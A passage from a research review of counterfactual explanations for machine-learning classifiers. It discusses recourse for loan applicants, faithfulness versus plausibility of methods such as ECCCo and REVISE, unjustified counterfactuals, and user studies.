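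The reply is more convincing for images than for loans, where a small change can make a borderline applicant creditworthy. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) explains that changing a feature that doesn't cause the outcome can flip the prediction without changing the outcome. Adversarial training makes a network resist changes according to their size, whether or not the feature causes the outcome. A network trained not to respond to a small false claim about pets will therefore also not respond to an equally small but real gain in income. A large enough false claim may still flip the prediction.

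The indirect evidence is mixed. In simulations by Leemann and colleagues, adversarial training made a simulated expert more likely to agree with the new decision, which supports the reply. Hardy and colleagues found that Growing Spheres counterfactuals were further from real members of the desired class for networks trained with a fixed radius than for adaptively trained networks. This is evidence against the reply, because if a fixed radius removed only the worthless counterfactuals, one would expect the remaining ones to resemble approved people more closely.

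A bank could address false improvement directly instead. In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) require advice to improve the applicant's real situation. They use causal knowledge to design a decision system that stays accurate after people act, so that those who improve also get accepted. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) warns that advice that ignores causes can encourage people to game the model, for instance by opening dummy credit-card accounts, and that the recourse then stops working when the lender retrains. In experiments on real and partly simulated credit data, taking causes into account reduced the incentive to game the model.

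Checking applicants' claims is another option. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which people can fake their features or improve them. Unqualified people chose to improve when selective institutions offered recourse and could detect cheating. A bank that verifies payslips has less need for a model that ignores small changes in income.

To test whether its advice works, a lender would need to know what happened after people acted on it. In *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026) use the term "recourse data" for outcomes from the same person before and after the recommended change. In their example, a student fails an exam, attends office hours as advised and retakes the exam two weeks later. The student may also be better rested or less stressed, so a pass doesn't prove that the office hours helped. Plečko and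 colleagues provide methods for estimating the effect of such advice from these paired records.

To test whether following the ordinary model's advice makes applicants more likely to repay, a lender would have to lend to refused applicants who followed it but whom the robust model would still refuse. It would also have to lend to a random group of similar applicants who had changed nothing. If both groups repaid equally often, the advice was worthless and the reply is correct. If those who followed the advice repaid noticeably more often, the robust model would have turned away people who had improved. With about 200 people in each group, the lender would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between repayment rates of 80% and 90%. Neither Krishna and colleagues nor Hardy and colleagues had data of this kind, so their results measure how much applicants would have to change, but not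 whether the changes would make them more likely to repay.

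## Whether a plausible counterfactual still describes the model

If faint noise can change a classifier's decision, the classifier has a fault that anyone relying on it would want to know about. Many of the borrowed methods return a realistic image or a believable applicant instead, which may hide the fault.

In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits. It was more than 90% accurate but had no protection against attacks. They then used three methods to turn the same 9 into a 7. The 2017 method returned an image almost indistinguishable from the original 9. The attack-based method of Schut and colleagues returned something that looked like an adversarial example. REVISE, which searches through a separate generative model, returned a much more convincing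 7. The network classified all three images as 7s with high confidence, so we can't use validity to judge which one describes the network best.

### Measuring faithfulness and plausibility separately

Implausibility is again the average distance from a counterfactual to real examples of the target class. Altmeyer and colleagues measure unfaithfulness the same way, but with examples drawn from the model instead of real ones.

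They draw these using the energy $E_\theta(x\mid y^+)$, which is minus the model's raw score for the target class $y^+$, as in counterfactual training. A low energy means that the input fits what the model associates with that class. Starting from a random input, they repeat the step

$$x_{j+1}=x_j-\frac{\epsilon_j^2}{2}\,\nabla_x E_\theta(x_j\mid y^+)+\epsilon_j r_j,$$

where $\epsilon_j$ is the step size and $r_j$ is random Gaussian noise. The gradient pulls the input towards low energy, and the noise keeps the samples varied.

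Their search method, ECCCo, uses the same energy. It minimises

$$L(x',y^+)+\lambda_1\,d(x,x')+\lambda_2\,E_\theta(x'\mid y^+)+\lambda_3\,\Omega(x').$$

The first two terms are the usual loss and distance. The last term, $\Omega$, penalises inputs for which the model's errors on held-out data leave more than one class plausible. ECCCo uses no generative model, so any realism in its counterfactuals must come from the classifier.

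The table shows results on the California Housing data for two ensembles of networks, one with ordinary training and one made up of joint energy models, which learn to generate realistic examples as well as classify them. ECCCo+ is the version of ECCCo that searches only along the directions in which the data vary most. Lower numbers are better.

| Method | Ordinary: unfaithfulness | Ordinary: implausibility | Joint energy: unfaithfulness | Joint energy: implausibility |
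|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| ECCCo+ | 3.88 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 0.60 |
| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Schut and colleagues | 4.00 | 1.15 | 1.59 | 1.10 |
| 2017 method | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |

The paper's best evidence that a plausible explanation can hide a poor model comes from comparing an ensemble of ordinary networks with an ensemble of joint energy models. For the ordinary networks, ECCCo's counterfactuals were the most faithful and the least plausible. ECCCo's counterfactuals were 64% less implausible for the joint energy models. REVISE's implausibility was almost the same for both ensembles, so a user couldn't tell from its realistic counterfactuals which ensemble had learned realistic patterns.

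Altmeyer and colleagues conclude that ECCCo's counterfactuals are plausible if and only if the model has learned plausible patterns. The table supports a strong tendency of this kind, but showing an exact equivalence would require an independent measure of what each model has learned.

The differences in faithfulness are smaller. For the ordinary networks, REVISE's unfaithfulness was only 7% higher than ECCCo's, and slightly lower than that of the 2017 method, which uses no outside model. On the digits, ECCCo scored 0.243 with the simple network, and its three rivals scored 0.247 or 0.248. On the housing data, nearly all of ECCCo's faithfulness advantage seems to come from the energy term. Removing that term raised ECCCo's unfaithfulness to 4.03 and 1.70, while removing the uncertainty penalty changed the scores by only 0.01.

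A more basic problem with the measure is that ordinary classifiers are trained to predict an input's class, not how probable the input is. Their raw scores and gradients can change without affecting any of the predicted probabilities, so two models that give identical probabilities for every input can have different "faithful" counterfactuals. The measure is more meaningful for joint energy models, whose training ties the raw scores to the data.

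If the toy bank's score serves as the raw score for approval, the energy keeps falling without limit in the direction $(3, 4)$. Balancing energy against squared distance alone, with $\lambda_1 = 1$, moves the applicant to $(1.6, 1.8)$ at $\lambda_2 = 0.4$ and to $(4, 5)$ at $\lambda_2 = 2$. The counterfactual can overshoot the real approved customers because a linear score contains no information about where they are. Altmeyer and colleagues found that ECCCo sometimes overshoots if its settings are poor.

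### Counterfactuals with no support in the data

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) look for a different fault in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*. A flexible model can predict a class in small pockets that contain no training examples of that class. They call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example of the same class without crossing the model's decision boundary. A counterfactual in an isolated pocket is unjustified because no such path exists.

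Their test for a person at $x$ works as follows:

1. Find the nearest training example that the model correctly puts in another class, and draw a ball around $x$ that just reaches it.
2. Fill the ball with random points and keep those that the model puts in that other class.
3. Link any two of these points that are less than a small distance $\epsilon$ apart. Points with a chain of links to the training example are justified.
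4. For the remaining groups, widen the search to the next nearest training example, and continue until each group either connects to one or stops growing.

In the test, 29% to 81% of the cases had unjustified counterfactuals nearby, depending on the data and model. Laugel and colleagues then ran three counterfactual methods on the riskiest cases, where at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. The last column gives the range across the three methods.

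| Data and model | Cases with an unjustified counterfactual nearby | Average share of nearby counterfactuals that were unjustified | Unjustified results in the riskiest cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons (artificial), random forest | 37% | 7% | 17–33% |
| Boston house prices, support vector machine | 29% | 6% | 0–7% |
| Boston house prices, random forest | 63% | 16% | 0–16% |
| COMPAS, random forest | 81% | 27% | 2–6% |

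The methods rarely returned one of these counterfactuals, even in the riskiest cases, despite the figure of 81% for COMPAS. This may be partly because the ball is larger for people far from the other class, so it includes pockets that a search for a nearby counterfactual might never reach.

An unjustified counterfactual still accurately describes what the model would do. If a random forest approves everyone in a pocket, an applicant who moves there gets the loan, at least until the bank retrains the forest. Laugel and colleagues are more concerned about users such as doctors, who could be misled by an explanation that matches no existing medical case. A developer, however, would want to find the pocket and remove it.

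A counterfactual can pass the test and still be wrong, because the test detects isolated pockets, which are only one of the ways a model can be wrong. The toy bank approves everyone on one side of a line, so a single correct approval in its training data justifies every counterfactual it could issue, including $(1.6, 1.8)$, which the stricter experts would refuse. Laugel and colleagues also mention early experiments suggesting that adversarial examples pass the test.

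### What each borrowed method describes

Retraining a model to be robust gives faithful explanations of the new model, but it doesn't tell people refused under the old model why they were refused. Using the new model to explain those earlier decisions would raise Freiesleben's objection to surrogates.

In their later work on counterfactual training, Altmeyer and colleagues use the two measurements to judge models. They say a model has "explanatory capacity" to the extent that its faithful counterfactuals are also plausible and actionable.

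A safety margin uses only the bank's own model, but it changes what the bank can truthfully tell an applicant. The bank would approve the toy applicant at $(1.72, 1.96)$, but it would be wrong to say that they needed to get that far, since $(1.6, 1.8)$ was enough. A bank can avoid misleading anyone by giving the boundary and the margin separately.

Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics also leave the explained classifier unchanged, but they use a second, robust network to measure how similar images are. Zaher and colleagues write that this robust geometry mainly drives the method's behaviour, whether or not the classifier itself is robust. They present this as a strength, but it is also a reason for caution for someone who wants to learn about the classifier, because the more the second network determines the result, the less the result can show about the classifier. They list their margin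 score, which compares counterfactuals with real images, under "faithfulness", but in this report's terms it measures plausibility.

Diffusion filters make counterfactuals depend on what a generator has learned about realistic images. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* tested whether filtered counterfactuals reveal faults that the researchers had deliberately put in the training data. In photographs of faces, a small copyright tag appeared more often with one expression than the other. In artificial images of a square, the background's brightness was correlated with the square's. All the malignant tissue samples came from one hospital and all the benign ones from another.

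A simulated user who knew the right answers looked at the counterfactuals and corrected the training data, and the researchers then retrained the model. The table's last column shows the share of the model's errors that retraining removed. The column before it shows how many of the successful counterfactuals also changed the decision of a new network trained to imitate the original.

| Planted fault | Method | Also changed the copy's decision | Errors removed |
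|---|---|---|---|
| Tag on faces | ACE | 56% | 38% |
| Tag on faces | DiME | 12% | 3% |
| Tag on faces | SCE | 100% | 70% |
| Background of squares | ACE | 100% | 0% |
| Background of squares | DiME | 28% | 9% |
| Background of squares | SCE | 96% | 93% |
| Hospital of tissue samples | ACE | 29% | 7% |
| Hospital of tissue samples | DiME | 45% | −4% |
| Hospital of tissue samples | SCE | 100% | 22% |

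ACE and DiME both use a diffusion model, yet many of their counterfactuals failed on the copy. They probably exploited quirks of the original network's weights, so filtering doesn't reliably remove adversarial changes. (ACE's perfect score on the squares means little, because it changed the original model's decision for only 3% of them.)

SCE, the paper's own method, combines a diffusion model with a smoother copy of the classifier, trained partly on adversarial examples. It follows the copy's gradients but stops only when the original classifier changes its decision. The test on a copy may favour SCE because SCE also searches with a copy. The share of errors removed is a fairer comparison, and SCE did best on that too.

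These results suggest that realism does not always hide faults. Without its diffusion model, SCE helped remove only 33% of the errors on the squares, down from 93%. Realism made this fault easier to find because the classifier relied on the background, which is visible, and a realistic picture can show a different background. None of the planted faults was a weakness to invisible noise, which a filter that erases noise would probably hide.

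### Whether any distance is neutral

Defenders of these methods can reply that nothing about the classifier determines which distance to use. Straight-line distance between pixels selects just one of a vast number of valid images. The convincing 7 and the nearly unchanged 9 are equally true examples of what the digit network classifies as a 7. If so, designers might as well choose a distance that produces changes people can understand. Browne and Swift's argument about meaning gives this reply some support.

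A plausible counterfactual isn't false just because another network helped to find it, as the reply says, but the reply is less convincing when the explanation stays much the same whatever the model has learned. This problem affects REVISE's plausibility scores on the housing data and the diffusion method that produced meaningful-looking changes even for a classifier with random weights. A useful test would run a method on two models with different known faults and check whether people can tell the explanations apart.

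Users can also draw the wrong conclusion from a valid counterfactual. Someone who sees only the convincing 7 may infer that the network needs a change that large before it classifies a 9 as a 7. Reporting the size of the smallest change of any kind that produces a 7, alongside the size of the plausible change, would correct this and require only one extra search.

How much the hidden fault matters depends on what the explanation is for. A developer who wants to know whether a model is safe from attackers should look for adversarial counterfactuals, because attackers will look for them too. A developer looking for visible shortcuts, like the copyright tag, may do better with a realistic counterfactual. An applicant who wants a loan can't act on a change that is only noise, and gains little from hearing that two more pets would have been enough. But if the applicant wants to contest the refusal,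 the counterfactual about pets is excellent evidence that the bank's model is unsound. Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactuals to help people both contest a decision and get a better one, though a single counterfactual may not do both.

### What people learn from counterfactuals

No study through 2026 seems to have tested whether adversarial or plausible counterfactuals better help people predict a model's behaviour. User tests with images are especially rare. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) counted only a handful of papers that included them.

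The nearest match, *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022), compared closest with plausible counterfactuals in an online game. Players fed a pack of aliens by choosing amounts of five plants, and a decision tree determined how much the pack grew. After every second round, each player saw a counterfactual, which was a choice that would have given a better result. One group saw the closest counterfactual, while the other saw only counterfactuals whose plant combinations occurred in the training data.

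Players who saw the closest counterfactuals did better than those who saw plausible ones, with significantly larger packs in the last two of the 12 rounds. Kuhl and colleagues had expected the plausible version to help more. The groups didn't differ in how useful they found the explanations, or in how well they could name the plants that mattered. The analysis covered 74 of the 100 players, excluding 10 from the closest group and 16 from the plausible one for inattention and similar problems.

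This is a reason not to assume that plausibility helps people learn. It is weaker evidence about loans or photographs, because nobody knows beforehand what aliens eat, so a realistic combination of plants looks no more sensible than any other. The closest counterfactuals were also short, readable changes, unlike invisible noise.

In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could work out what an image classifier relies on. The classifier distinguished two kinds of abstract animal by leg position, but it had also learned to use colour and, to a lesser extent, shape. Some participants saw counterfactuals made by running the classifier's own network backwards, which required no second network. Others saw only a grid of ordinary images, sorted by the classifier's output.

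Among 192 participants across all conditions, those shown counterfactuals judged 84.5% of the features correctly and those shown the grid 80.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Those shown counterfactuals were more accurate about the colour bias (82% against 59%) but less accurate about the background (79% against 96%), which had no consistent effect on the classifier. The counterfactuals changed the background very slightly, and 12 participants took this to mean that it mattered, so showing every small change a network makes can also mislead people.

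People can often guess a machine's label for an adversarial image, as Zhou and Firestone found in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), but that doesn't show that seeing the image helps them predict anything else.

In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026), 167 people rated 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Only one of seven standard measures correlated significantly with the overall rating across all three datasets, and only weakly (0.31). That measure compares how close a counterfactual is to its new class and to the other classes. Distance from the original input and closeness to the training data both had correlations below 0.1. Some correlations were stronger within single datasets, but their direction differed between the mushroom and obesity data. The study could reliably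 detect only large effects within each dataset, and all the counterfactuals came from one method.

*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared ordinary counterfactuals, counterfactuals that give a range of values, feature-importance scores and no explanation. It did not confirm earlier findings that ordinary counterfactuals improve understanding and trust. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) does ask people to predict a model's behaviour with and without explanations, but the explanations are a language model's own verbal accounts.

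The same design would suit the missing comparison. Participants would predict a classifier's decisions, see either adversarial or plausible counterfactuals, and then predict its decisions on new inputs. The choice of new inputs could determine which type of counterfactual appears more helpful. Plausible counterfactuals would probably help more with ordinary photographs and adversarial ones with tampered photographs, so a fair test would need to include both kinds of photograph and report the results separately.
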